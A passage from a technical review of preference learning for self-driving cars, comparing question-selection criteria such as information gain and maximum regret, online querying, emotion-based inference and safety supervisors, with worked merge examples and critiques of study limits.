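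Demonstrations then give a rough estimate of the weights, and the answers to questions refine that estimate. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) also keeps the demonstration as an option in the questions. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and if they prefer one of the new ones, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. At least one option is therefore always reasonable, and a ranking of three can give up to 2.6 bits of information. But the passenger has to remember one more drive, and ranking three drives is more work than picking one of two.

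In simulations, this method, called DemPref, learned faster than a standard method that only asked questions. In a study with 15 people and a real robot arm, participants thought DemPref was better at learning what they wanted than a method that used only demonstrations, and they preferred to train the robot with it. That study didn't test a method that used only questions, so it doesn't show whether adding demonstrations improves on questions alone.

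Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot gains the most information by collecting demonstrations before it asks questions. A car can adapt its questions to a demonstration and skip those the demonstration already answers. The researchers assume that the passenger drives the same way whatever the car has asked, so waiting doesn't make a demonstration more informative. This assumption may not hold for people who discover what they want only when they see the alternatives, a possibility that Basu and colleagues raise. The result also doesn't establish whether a demonstration is worth the effort. Since many people want a car to drive more cautiously than they do, the belief it forms from demonstrations should be weak enough for a few answers to overturn it.

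### Correcting what the demonstrations got wrong

People can't focus on everything while they demonstrate. A driver concentrating on the speed of a merge may leave whatever gap results. The car would see gaps of all sizes and might conclude that the driver doesn't care about the gap. It would then have to use its first few questions to correct that mistake.

Merker and colleagues correct the starting belief before the robot asks anything. They sort the features into three groups: well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. They find the poorly taught ones with a test from their earlier work, based on variance in the demonstrations, since only features the person attended to should show a consistent pattern. For the irrelevant ones, they ask a language model ten times whether a typical person would consider the feature necessary for the task, and take the majority answer.

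They then fit a bell curve to the belief from the demonstrations and edit it feature by feature:

- For well-taught features, they keep the estimated weights and their uncertainty.
- For poorly taught features, they discard the estimate and make the belief flat.
- For irrelevant features, they centre the weight on zero, more tightly if the language model's answers agreed.

Nearly all the uncertainty is now in the poorly taught features, so information gain picks questions about them without any change to the criterion.

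The robot also tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on it when they compare the two trajectories. To interpret the answers, it uses a choice model with a separate β for every feature:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sum over features of β × weight × (first − second)))

where "first" and "second" are the values of that feature in the two trajectories. For features that the person has been told to focus on, β keeps its usual value, and for all others it is zero.

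In the simulations, a robot arm carried a kitchen utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop, with ten simulated demonstrations that neglected one or two features. Each belief was scored by the true reward of the trajectories that the robot rated highest. Across 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the corrected belief did 13.0 per cent better than the uncorrected one after five questions and 11.3 per cent better after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in one combination. Fitting a bell curve without editing it made the results worse, so the gain came from the edits. When the test wrongly classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, the robot discarded good information and started from a worse position.

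The coffee study tested 12 people in four conditions: the corrected belief alone, the explanation alone, both, and neither. Participants answered ten questions for each of two neglected features, the distance to the laptop and the distance to a person. The corrected belief and the explanation each significantly improved how well the robot recovered the reward (p < .001 for each). Their separate effects were about equal, and together they helped more than the sum of those effects (p = .002).

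The explanation made the questions easier to answer (p = .002) and their purpose clearer (p = .026), and it reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But people didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't significantly prefer the conditions with explanations.

These are large effects for such a small study, but the conditions were favourable. The participants gave no demonstrations, so the neglected features came from a simulated demonstrator, and the robot received the correct grouping of features instead of having to work it out. Nobody has tried the whole process with one person, or in a car.

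### When the question steers the answer

Asking people to focus on one feature can change what they choose. On the motorway merge, the hurried passenger normally merges behind only 2 per cent of the time, but does so 88 per cent of the time when following an instruction to consider only the gap. A car that treated the choice to merge behind as an ordinary answer would then assign a 97.6 per cent probability to the passenger being cautious.

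Merker and colleagues' model avoids this mistake by setting β to zero for progress, but the answer then provides little information. Both passengers like a larger gap, so the merge question provides only 0.03 bits about which of them is in the car, down from 0.47. The car needs to learn how much gap the passenger would give up for progress, and it can't learn that from a passenger who ignores progress. The simulations showed the same problem when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature. Explanations helped at first, but the results declined with more questions because the robot learned about that feature without learning how to balance it against the others.

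The correction also fails if people don't follow the instruction. One participant said they liked balancing the features themselves. If a hurried passenger does this and chooses to merge ahead, a car that assumes they considered only the gap will treat the choice as evidence that they like small gaps.

The user study can't show how serious this is for matters of taste, because the researchers had told the participants what to want, including that the robot should stay away from the laptop. A participant who then heard that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop only had to pick the trajectory that stayed further away. But if a passenger has never thought about following distance, hearing that the car is uncertain about it could create a preference for longer gaps.

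Asking for the reason after the choice, as Basu and colleagues did, avoids influencing the first choice, but later choices may still change once passengers expect the follow-up. The car could instead give a gentler cue, telling the passenger that the two drives differ mainly in the gap without asking them to ignore everything else. A manufacturer can check whether any such cue influences answers by leaving it out of some questions and testing whether the weights learned with the cue predict the answers given without it.

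## Learning the weights or learning how to drive

Many different weights lead the car to choose the same drive, and the drive is all that passengers experience. A car that chooses questions by information gain still tries to tell all the plausible weights apart, including those that lead to the same drive.

Suppose the car has narrowed the passenger down to two candidates, the hurried one, with weights of 2 on progress and 1 on the gap, and a moderate one, with weights of 1.5 on both. Question B, which trades 30 metres of progress for 30 metres of gap, would give the car 0.21 bits of information about which passenger it has. This information is useless if the car only has to make the motorway merge, because both passengers prefer to merge ahead. Merging ahead gains 30 metres of progress for 20 metres of gap, which the hurried passenger prefers by 4 units of reward and the moderate one by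 1.5.

A much smaller difference in weights can reverse which drive a passenger prefers. Suppose two passengers both have a progress weight of 1, but one has a gap weight of 1.45 and the other 1.55. The first prefers to merge ahead and the second behind, even though the cosine similarity between their weights is 0.9995. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the same effect with an obstacle. A planner takes the tightest detour round one side for many different weights, then suddenly switches to the other side once the weight on a short path is high enough.

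The flip matters little, because each of these two passengers would lose only 0.1 units of reward from the merge the other prefers. To choose which differences to ask about, the car needs an estimate of how much reward a passenger would lose if it got them wrong.

### Two drives that suit different passengers

Regret measures this loss:

regret = reward of the passenger's best drive − reward of the drive the car chose

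Both rewards use the passenger's true weights. The car doesn't know these, but for any two candidates it can compute the regret of planning for one when the passenger is actually the other. If it plans for the cautious passenger and merges behind, a hurried passenger loses 4 units. If it plans for the hurried passenger and merges ahead, a cautious one loses 1. The regret between the hurried and moderate passengers is zero both ways.

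Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, used this to choose questions. For each pair of candidates, a and b, the car computes

score = P(a) × P(b) × (regret if it plans for a and the passenger is b + regret if it plans for b and the passenger is a)

It then takes the pair with the highest score and shows the passenger the best drives for a and for b. Each drive is therefore ideal for one plausible passenger and bad for another. At even odds, the pair of hurried and cautious passengers scores 0.25 × (4 + 1) = 1.25, while the pair of hurried and moderate passengers scores zero, so the car would ask about the merge itself.

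The original version measures regret as a ratio of costs, except in driving, where it uses one minus a ratio of rewards. Later papers use the difference, which is easier to interpret because, unlike a ratio, it stays the same when a constant is added to every reward.

The car doesn't have to consider how the passenger might answer, so the score takes less computation than information gain. But the car needs to find the best drive for any set of weights, which Ellis and colleagues see as a practical problem. In the driving tests, Wilde and colleagues prepared the best drives for 200 sets of weights in advance and chose among the 40,000 possible pairs.

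Ignoring the answers can also lead the car to ask a worse question, because the score measures how much the car would lose by mistaking one passenger for another, not how much the answer would help. If the passenger is equally likely to be hurried or cautious, a car that asks nothing should merge ahead, with an expected loss of 0.5 units. Asking about the merge first would reduce this to 0.17, but asking question B would reduce it to 0.12, because the cautious passenger answers B more reliably. Maximum regret would choose the merge question, which is slightly worse, even for a car that will only ever make this merge.

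The criterion may also favour extreme candidates. The simulated users in the 2020 study had weights drawn from every direction, including some who preferred not to follow the road. The regret between such a user and an ordinary passenger is very large, so a car with the same starting belief could use its first questions to rule out preferences that no real passenger has. A starting belief that treats those preferences as unlikely would avoid this.

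### Maximum regret against information gain

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with the information gain method of Bıyık and colleagues on three tasks, with ten questions in each of 200 runs. The simulated users answered according to the softmax model, but the maximum regret method used a cruder model in which people pick the better option 85 per cent of the time, however much the options differ. The main measure was path error, the amount by which the learned behaviour is worse than the best possible, as a fraction of the best.

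In a driving simulation with four features, information gain learned the weights more accurately, but the car drove about equally well with either method. Maximum regret had the lower path error between the second and eighth questions, and information gain had a slightly lower error in the last two. In a harder version with more features, such as sideways acceleration and the smallest distance to the other car, information gain improved little after the sixth question and ended with a median error of about 0.05. The error for maximum regret was close to zero by the eighth question.

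The gap was widest in the third task, where a mobile robot had to learn which of 18 areas of a building its user wanted it to use or avoid. Maximum regret found the best route in nearly every run after five questions. Information gain had an average error of about 0.15 after eight questions, although its median error had reached zero. Both methods learned the weights equally badly. Behaviour is clearly the better measure here, because a robot travelling between two points doesn't need to learn its user's preferences about areas far from any sensible route.

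Maximum regret's questions were also easier to answer under the choice model. In the simple driving task, simulated users had a 94 per cent chance of picking the better drive, against 84 per cent with information gain. In the harder driving task the figures were 96 and 92 per cent, and with the mobile robot both methods reached 99 per cent. The questions were probably easier because drives that are best for very different passengers also differ a lot in reward.

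However, these probabilities come from a formula, and the 2020 study had no human participants. The ease ratings that Tung and colleagues collected support showing options that are each best for some plausible person, as maximum regret does. The ratings are not evidence for the score maximum regret uses to choose between those options, because Tung and colleagues' method used information gain instead.

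Wilde and colleagues' 2021 slider study included maximum regret only in its simulations. The table shows the results for driving with ten features, when users could pick either drive or call them about equal. Reward is shown as a share of the best possible reward.

| Criterion | Alignment after 20 questions | Reward after 5 questions | Reward after 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
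| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Random questions | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

With maximum regret, the car learned the weights hardly better than with random questions, yet it drove nearly as well as with information gain. Early on, maximum regret led information gain in driving by a small margin here and a larger one with the slider, where it scored 0.96 against 0.92 after five questions. A passenger who will answer only a few questions might therefore be better off with maximum regret.

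But in the same simulations, when answers had little noise, maximum regret predicted users' answers to new, random comparisons worse than random questions did. Wilde and colleagues explain that it concentrates on drives close to the best and learns little about how to compare mediocre ones. This could matter when traffic makes the passenger's favourite drive impossible. The study's two experiments with people tested only information gain and random questions, so they don't show whether real users find maximum regret's questions easier or prefer the resulting behaviour.

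### Choosing what counts as the same

Maximum regret considers only each passenger's best drive. Ellis and colleagues developed a more general criterion, in which the designer decides what it means for two sets of weights to be equivalent. The designer supplies a function f that is high when two sets of weights lead to similar behaviour. The car then picks the question after which the candidates left in its belief should agree most:

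score = average, over the possible answers, of the average f between two sets of weights drawn from the belief after that answer

Ideally, the car would measure agreement with the passenger's true weights. It doesn't know them, so it treats each candidate set of weights in turn as the true one. Once all the plausible candidates would make the car drive the same way, asking more questions adds nothing.

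As with information gain, Bayes' rule gives a second form of the score that needs only the samples the car already has:

score = sum over answers of (average of P(answer given w) × P(answer given w′) × f(w, w′)) / (average of P(answer given w))

where w and w′ are sets of weights from the current belief.

Suppose the passenger is equally likely to be hurried, moderate or cautious, and the car only has to make the motorway merge. Let f be 1 if two passengers prefer the same merge and 0 if they don't. Before the car asks any questions, the score is 0.56.

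| Question | Information gain (bits) | Agreement on the merge after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m of progress for 60 m of gap | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 60 m of progress for 30 m of gap | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Motorway merge (30 m for 20 m) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| B (30 m for 30 m) | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The first two questions are mirror images, so they have the same information gain. The first mostly separates the hurried passenger from the other two, and the second separates the cautious one. Only the cautious passenger wants the car to merge behind, so the second question is much more useful for deciding how to merge. Question B gives considerably more information than asking about the merge directly, but it is no more useful for that decision.

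Information gain is the special case of this criterion where f is the logarithm of the probability that the updated belief assigns to the weights. If f makes the score adaptive submodular, choosing questions greedily also achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible improvement. But Ellis and colleagues concede that common criteria in this field lack that property, so the guarantee may seldom apply.

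The function f, which compares two sets of weights, was tested in three versions. The first checks whether each set predicts the choices implied by the other. The second compares how the two sets rank a list of trajectories. The third is the EPIC distance, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which compares two reward functions without training a robot on either. A small EPIC distance from the true reward predicts low regret.

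In all three experiments, the system asked questions in one setting and used the learned reward in another. Software answered the questions, and about 95 per cent of its answers agreed with the true reward.

- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten of the features were spread evenly around zero in a bell curve during the questions but always close to −1 or 1 afterwards.
- In a simulation of a robot feeding a patient, the software learned where to hold the spoon with one model of robot arm and then had to apply this to another.
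- In a language task, the software learned what makes a good Reddit comment from a forum about pets' health, then judged comments on a philosophy forum.

The new criterion beat information gain in all three, by up to 85 per cent. The version of f that matched the final measure usually did best, but on the Reddit comments, the version that predicts choices ended up ahead even when the final measure was the ranking of trajectories.

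These results are encouraging, but the comparison favoured the new criterion. Designers gave it examples of the setting in which the reward would be used but did not give them to information gain, and both were scored on the measures that the new criterion was built to improve. A car that records its owner's usual routes would have such examples, but a robotaxi picking up a stranger would have to guess at them. None of the experiments involved driving or real people answering questions.

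In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) still use information gain but seek information about regret instead of the weights. They want a low probability of any large loss, because the average loss can be low despite rare but serious mistakes. For each situation, their software estimates whether each alternative to the planned action would be no better, slightly better or much better. It then requests the demonstration expected to provide the most information about these labels. They prove a limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed, even if the person makes mistakes. So far they have tested the method only in small grid worlds, but the same idea could apply to preference questions.

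### Asking during the drive

A car can avoid even more unnecessary questions by waiting until it has a decision to make. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, have the car consider at every step whether to ask the passenger to choose between two actions, such as slowing down and changing lanes. The benefit of asking is

benefit = P(first answer) × value of the best action after it + P(second answer) × value of the best action after it − value of the best action now

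where the value of an action is the reward the car expects from then on, averaged over its belief. The car asks the question with the largest benefit, but only if this exceeds a threshold. (The printed formula picks the best action separately for each set of weights, as if the car already knew them, which would make every question worth exactly zero. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

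If the car considers the passenger equally likely to be hurried or cautious, asking about the merge reduces the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.17 units, a benefit of 0.33. If the car is already 95 per cent sure that the passenger is hurried, it will merge ahead whatever the answer, so the benefit is zero. The answer would still provide 0.14 bits of information, so a car that chose questions only for the information they provide might interrupt the passenger to ask.

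The calculation includes only the next question and none after it, which makes it too pessimistic. It also values each action as if the car will know the passenger's preferences from then on, which makes it too optimistic. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors partly cancel out, but they haven't proved it.

Researchers tested the method in a simulation of a crowded highway. The car could change lanes to either side, speed up, slow down or carry on, and simulated users differed in their preferred lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. In one case, the car was stuck behind a slower vehicle and couldn't move further left. An aggressive driver would have overtaken on the right and a calmer one would have slowed down, so the car asked the user which they preferred.

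One rival method asked at random moments, and another asked whenever the value of the best action was very uncertain. The new method scored significantly higher than both while asking fewer questions on average. The researchers also varied the threshold from 0.002 to 1.25 to see how performance depended on the number of questions. The new method generally scored higher than its rivals when asking a similar number of questions. A manufacturer could use the resulting curve to find when more questions stop being worth the interruption. Because the threshold is in units of reward, the manufacturer also wouldn't have to value a passenger's time in bits.

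Twenty-two people then took five simulated drives with each method, without knowing which was which. The table shows their average ratings, from 1 to 7, and the number of questions. Speed error is the difference between the car's average speed and the person's preferred speed, for those who cared more about speed than about their lane.

| | Expected benefit | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
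| Asked at important moments | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Drove the way I wanted | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Speed error | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeats of the question just asked | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

Participants rated the new method significantly better than the random method on every statement, but significantly better than the uncertainty method only on asking at important moments. The uncertainty method was also a weak baseline, since most of its questions repeated the one before, and a simple rule against repetition would have improved it. The study is still useful because it involved real people and driving, and it suggests that people notice when a car asks at a sensible time.

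The method's main limitation is that the passenger has to answer at once. The simulation could wait for an answer, but in real traffic the chance to overtake may disappear while the passenger is reading the question. Myers and colleagues suggest having the car predict decisions several steps ahead and ask earlier, but a prediction about traffic may be wrong by the time the answer arrives.

### Roads the car has not seen

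The case for learning the exact weights is that a car can't be sure where it will need them. On the first motorway, the difference between the hurried and the moderate passenger didn't matter. Suppose that on a busier one, merging ahead gains 50 metres of progress and gives up 60 metres of gap. The hurried passenger prefers to merge ahead, by 4 units, but the moderate one now prefers to merge behind, by 1.5. A car that had skipped question B as a waste of time wouldn't know whether to merge ahead or behind.

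Accurate weights would give the right answer on both motorways, as long as the features capture what the passenger cares about. Low regret on the first motorway doesn't guarantee the right answer on the second. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that a car can come arbitrarily close to perfect in one situation and still earn almost none of the possible reward in another.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In the 2020 study, Wilde and colleagues took 200 random estimates of each of 40 users' weights and compared how well the car drove in one traffic situation with how well it drove when the other car started elsewhere. The path error in the first situation had a correlation of 0.92 with the path error in the new ones, while the error in the weights had a correlation of only 0.28. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted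 the path error in new situations, because learning about the areas along one route is of little use for those along another.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora later found a much weaker correlation between rewards in old and new situations in the same driving simulator. They computed it separately for different users and situations, and it averaged 0.48 and ranged from −0.57 to 0.90. The earlier study appears to have pooled its users, which can raise the correlation if some users are easier to satisfy than others in every situation. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a single passenger.

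These results mean that the car should calculate regret for more than one road, not that regret is a worse target than the weights. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about learned rewards in general. A small enough error in the reward guarantees low regret, but for any fixed error, there are realistic sets of training data for which the regret can still be high. This happens mainly because the situations the software encounters when it acts on what it has learned differ from those in its training data.

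A car can prepare for this by varying the scenes in its questions. In simulations with ten users, Tung and colleagues found that their method learned more slowly or less accurately when it couldn't redesign the surroundings. Another method, which asked about only one environment, stopped improving after about eight questions, at around 60 per cent accuracy, because some features never varied in that environment. The full method reached between 91 and almost 100 per cent, depending on the task.

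The generalised criterion could use the same variety if a designer defined f as agreement across a large sample of merges, roundabouts and overtaking manoeuvres, weighted by how often the car is likely to meet them. For a commuter's car, the sample might come mostly from one motorway, and many differences in weights would be irrelevant. For a car that might go anywhere, almost any difference would change some drive, so the car would need to learn nearly as much detail as it would with information gain, but it would still ask first about the differences that matter most to passengers.

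## Using preference questions in a car

In the driving studies so far, people answered the car's questions by watching simulated drives. A real car could show its passenger clips too, but a clip doesn't convey acceleration. Suppose a car travelling at 22 metres per second speeds up to merge ahead of another car, covering 250 metres in ten seconds instead of the 220 it would cover at a constant speed. It could accelerate at 0.6 metres per second squared the whole way, or at 3 metres per second squared for about a second and then hold its speed. The two merges would look much the same on a screen, but a passenger would feel the second as a shove in the back.

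### Comparing rides instead of clips

The car could try both ways of driving and ask afterwards which ride was better. The passenger would have to remember the first ride while judging the second, and on a commute the next similar merge might be a day away. If the second ride directly follows the first, any nausea carries over, so the answer may depend on the order.

The traffic will also have changed between the two rides, so a passenger might prefer yesterday's merge because the motorway was empty. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* that a comparison is only meaningful if both trajectories start from the same state. Otherwise people tend to prefer whichever had the better start, which reveals little about how well the controller did. El Hasnaouy and colleagues tested their method on a simulated system of oscillating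 masses, which can start from the same position every time, but a car can't recreate the same traffic.

Some options are too dangerous to try at all. Others are safe but unpleasant, and including them is worse in a real ride than in a video, because the passenger has to sit through the ride, while a clip takes only ten seconds.

### Emotions in place of answers

In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) infer preferences from the passenger's emotions during each drive, so the passenger doesn't have to recall and compare whole trips. They assume that the car can measure these emotions, for example with a system that monitors the occupants. Given two drives, the software records that the passenger preferred the one with the higher average emotion score.

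Their controller learns three weights, for speed, motion sickness and acceleration comfort. Every quarter of a second, it plans the next ten seconds of driving so as to minimize

cost = 0.5 × (speed weight × speed cost + sickness weight × sickness cost + comfort weight × acceleration cost) + 0.5 × collision cost

The three learned weights are positive and add up to 1. The sickness cost comes from a model of how nausea builds up in a particular person, which it scores from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). Sickness needs its own term because it depends on the whole ride so far, so the same braking may be harmless in the first minute and unpleasant in the tenth. The cost rises steeply just below a score of 1, where symptoms become noticeable.

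After every eight drives, the software picks up to eight pairs of recorded drives, labels them by their emotion scores and updates its belief about the weights with the softmax model. It picks the pairs by volume removal, which can rate two nearly identical drives as highly as an informative pair. The only safeguard is a filter that removes pairs whose features differ by less than about a hundred-millionth, which in practice means only numerically identical drives. With a real sensor, measurement noise would often determine which of two similar drives had the higher emotion score. El Hasnaouy and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their own uncertainty score, so they multiply that score by a term that grows with the distance between the two trajectories, and the same change would help here.

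Choosing pairs well matters less in this system than in one that asks questions. After 256 drives, the car has an emotion score for each drive, so it can rank the two drives in any of the 32,640 possible pairs without further effort from the passenger. Selecting a few pairs saves only computation. The passenger's burden is sitting through the drives, which last up to a minute each and can take more than four hours in total. Mo and colleagues didn't compare volume removal with any other criterion for choosing pairs, so their results don't show whether it helped.

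They tested the controller in a simulation of a three-lane highway with 18 other vehicles. Formulas produced the emotions of three imaginary passengers:

- Alice's score is simply the car's speed.
- Bob's score is the speed, minus penalties for acceleration, braking, cornering and sickness.
- Zoey's score rises with speed until her sickness reaches 1, and then drops below −1,000.

Pairing each passenger with low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness made nine scenarios. For each scenario, the table compares equal weights with the learned ones on four test drives that the software had not learned from. The last two columns describe the car with the learned weights. Emotion scores aren't comparable between passengers.

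| Passenger and susceptibility | Mean emotion, equal weights | Mean emotion, learned weights | Shortest time to collision (average) | Steps with a safety intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, low | 17.34 | 18.82 | 2.7 s | 2.3% |
| Alice, medium | 19.82 | 20.07 | 3.5 s | 1.4% |
| Alice, high | 17.94 | 19.84 | 1.6 s | 4.3% |
| Bob, low | 15.43 | 15.49 | 4.5 s | 1.3% |
| Bob, medium | 15.85 | 15.10 | 4.1 s | 1.1% |
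| Bob, high | 13.78 | 14.09 | 3.8 s | 0.6% |
| Zoey, low | 0.69 | 0.76 | 3.1 s | 2.0% |
| Zoey, medium | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3.0 s | 1.9% |
| Zoey, high | 0.75 | −33.25 | 3.3 s | 1.8% |

Mean emotion improved in seven of the nine scenarios. This is modest evidence, because nine coin tosses would give seven or more heads about 9 per cent of the time, and some of the gains are tiny. When Alice had low or medium susceptibility, only one of the four test drives improved, but by enough to raise the average.

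With high susceptibility, Zoey's sickness peaked at 1.08 on one of her four test drives. It stayed at 1 or above for less than eight seconds, but that was enough to make her average poor. Mo and colleagues explain that a smooth weighted sum can't guarantee that her sickness stays below a threshold. The comparisons may have made this worse, because they record only that one drive was worse than another, not by how much. If a passenger has a limit like Zoey's, the car would do better to enforce it than to weigh it against speed.

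The learned weights are also hard to interpret. Bob's formula penalizes sickness heavily, yet when his susceptibility was high, the learned weights were 0.03 for sickness and 0.42 for comfort. Acceleration causes sickness, so the two costs rise together, and very different weights can explain the same comparisons. Mo and colleagues also tested one version without the sickness term and another without the acceleration term. Each had the highest mean emotion in four scenarios, compared with one for the full version.

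All of this assumes that emotion scores reflect the driving. A real passenger may frown at a message on their phone or smile during a conversation, and the car would treat both as reactions to its driving. Answering a question takes the passenger some effort, but the answer is about the ride.

### Why preferences shouldn't set the safety margin

Mo and colleagues keep the weight on collision cost fixed, so that learning changes only the balance between speed, sickness and comfort. This makes sense because a car can't offer a crash as one of its options, so passengers only choose between drives without a crash. Someone who keeps choosing the faster merge may be willing to accept more risk or may trust the car to stay safe, and their answers would be the same in both cases. A passenger who does accept the risk also can't accept it on behalf of people in other cars.

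But a fixed weight doesn't fully protect safety, because the planner adds the costs together and can still exchange one for another. The collision cost depends on the time to collision, which is how long it would take the car to hit another vehicle if both kept moving as they are:

collision cost = (1 − time to collision / 5 seconds)²

The cost for time to collision is zero from five seconds upwards. Driving at 20 metres per second instead of 17 reduces the speed cost by 0.062. With equal weights, a third of this reduction counts, and the planner would let the time to collision fall to 4.3 seconds. With all the weight on speed, it would let it fall to 3.75 seconds. The table shows the same tendency. Almost all of Alice's learned weight is on speed, and her shortest times to collision averaged between 1.6 and 3.5 seconds, compared with between 3.8 and 4.5 for Bob.

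Preferences cannot override a hard limit. In the motorway example, the car must stay at least 25 metres from every other vehicle, however large the weight on progress. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) belongs to a line of work that keeps preference learning within such limits by using temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "always stay at least 25 metres away".

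Mo and colleagues instead add a safety supervisor, a separate program that the learned weights don't affect. Before each command, it checks whether the plan would take the car off the road or too close to another vehicle within the next 1.5 seconds. If so, it tries a fixed list of simple commands and chooses the safe one that changes the car's speed and direction least. If none is safe, it chooses the command that delays the predicted violation longest. The supervisor intervened in 1.621 per cent of the control steps during learning, or about four steps in each one-minute drive.

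The car had no collisions in 2,304 learning drives and 1,188 test drives. Mo and colleagues are clear that this is not a formal guarantee, and there are several reasons why it can't be one:

- The supervisor relies on a prediction of what other drivers will do, and they may do something else.
- It looks only 1.5 seconds ahead. At the top speed of 25 metres per second, the car covers 37.5 metres in that time but needs 78 metres to stop with the hardest braking the planner allows. The planner looks further ahead, but it only weighs the risk of a collision against other costs.
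- Sometimes no command on the list is safe. This happened on 49 steps.
- The emergency commands can break other limits. The car exceeded its normal limits on motion in 106 steps, 90 of them when the planner failed to find a solution and 16 when the supervisor took over. In the worst case, the sideways acceleration was 11.7 metres per second squared, more than five times the limit and stronger than gravity.

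The number of drives is also small for judging safety. Even if all of them had been equally risky, 3,492 drives without a collision couldn't rule out a collision rate of about one in 1,200 drives, or one every 20 hours of driving. A version of the controller without the acceleration term had a collision during learning. Mo and colleagues say that the supervisor and the fallback must obey the same motion limits as the planner before anyone tries the system in a real car.

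### Searching the planner's settings directly

The methods so far learn what a passenger cares about and then plan a drive to match. Preferential Bayesian optimisation skips the first step. The car drives with two planner settings, and the passenger says which ride was better. The car then uses a Gaussian process to estimate how much the passenger would like each possible setting, so preferring one ride also raises the estimates for similar settings. The car doesn't have to assume that the passenger judges rides by the planner's own formula.

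In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) applied this to a planner with five settings, which penalize acceleration, braking, cornering, and sudden changes in forward or sideways acceleration. The planner enforces physical and safety requirements as constraints, so no setting can override them.

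To choose the two rides, they score each pair by

score = expected value of (the better of the two rides, in the passenger's opinion)

Suppose again that the passenger is equally likely to be hurried or cautious, and that the hurried setting leads to merging ahead and the cautious one to merging behind. In units of ten metres, the hurried passenger values merging ahead at 53 and merging behind at 49, while the cautious passenger values them at 31 and 32. Offering both merges scores 0.5 × 53 + 0.5 × 32 = 42.5. Offering the merge ahead twice scores 42, and offering the merge behind twice scores 40.5. Unlike volume removal, this score therefore gives no special credit to identical rides. It also favours pairs in which at least one ride is likely to be good, which suits a passenger who has to sit through both.

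However, Theiner and colleagues found that tuning more than three settings with this method took an impractical number of rides, many of which would have been uncomfortable. They therefore added a virtual decision-maker, a program that answers comparisons in the passenger's place before the real questions begin.

The researchers built the virtual decision-maker from 22 laps that experienced drivers drove on a 2.4-kilometre handling track, with instructions to drive either comfortably or quickly. Given two simulated laps, it picks the one more like the human laps. It compared pairs of settings from a grid of 3,125 combinations, and the researchers kept the 243 pairs with the clearest difference. The learning software treats these answers as much noisier than the passenger's, so the passenger's answers prevail when the two disagree.

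In the run the paper describes in detail, the ordinary method needed about 60 comparisons to find a setting as good as the one the improved method tried in its first comparison. At two laps per comparison, that is 288 kilometres of driving. The improved method did better in all the repeated runs, five with each method, and mostly avoided excessive speeds and needlessly slow cornering.

The experiment used laps from real drivers, but the passenger was a program built from one of the five recorded driving styles. The virtual decision-maker used the other four. The simulated passenger's preferences were therefore based on how a person drives, on the same track and by the same kind of measure. Real passengers often want a car to be more cautious than they are, so the first suggestions could be too fast for them. The experiment can't show how many answers it would take to correct this.

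A follow-up by Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, uses the virtual decision-maker's numerical scores instead of its choices. The more consistent of their two versions works as follows:

passenger's liking for a setting = estimate from the drivers' data + correction learned from the passenger's answers

The passenger was again simulated. After 100 simulated evaluations, and before the passenger's first answer, both versions had found settings as good as those the ordinary method reached after 10 to 15 comparisons. This would save a passenger 20 to 30 drives.

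Both studies tested on a single track. Settings that suit a passenger there may not suit them in city traffic, and the car would have no weights to infer why the passenger liked those settings.

### Personal driving styles without chosen questions

Other researchers personalise a car without having it choose questions. For *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 people fill in a questionnaire about themselves and drive 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Their software learns to link a person's profile to the way they drive, so it can predict a new user's style from the questionnaire alone. Users can adjust that style for a particular trip with remarks such as "I'm late for work".

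Ten evaluators compared the car's driving with recordings of the drivers it was meant to resemble. For four drivers, including two the system had not trained on, the evaluators rated the similarity between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10. This is a good result for imitation, but it doesn't show that the drivers would enjoy the ride.

Drive My Way also treats safety differently from Mo and colleagues' controller. During training, an aggressive instruction lowers the minimum time to collision that the software has to maintain. On the test routes, which ended at the first collision, the success rate was 67 per cent with aggressive instructions and 72 per cent with conservative ones. The car still performed better than the system it was built on, but a passenger who says they are late probably isn't agreeing to more failures.

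*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the user a slider from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). The software learns what the slider means from pairwise comparisons, using the same softmax model as the preference-learning methods, but the answers come from a scoring rule instead of people. The rule counts a moment of driving as more aggressive if the car is faster, uses more throttle, or is close to another vehicle. In 20 simulated scenarios, the car safely completed 92 per cent of the distance on average, compared with 79 per cent for a version with three fixed styles.

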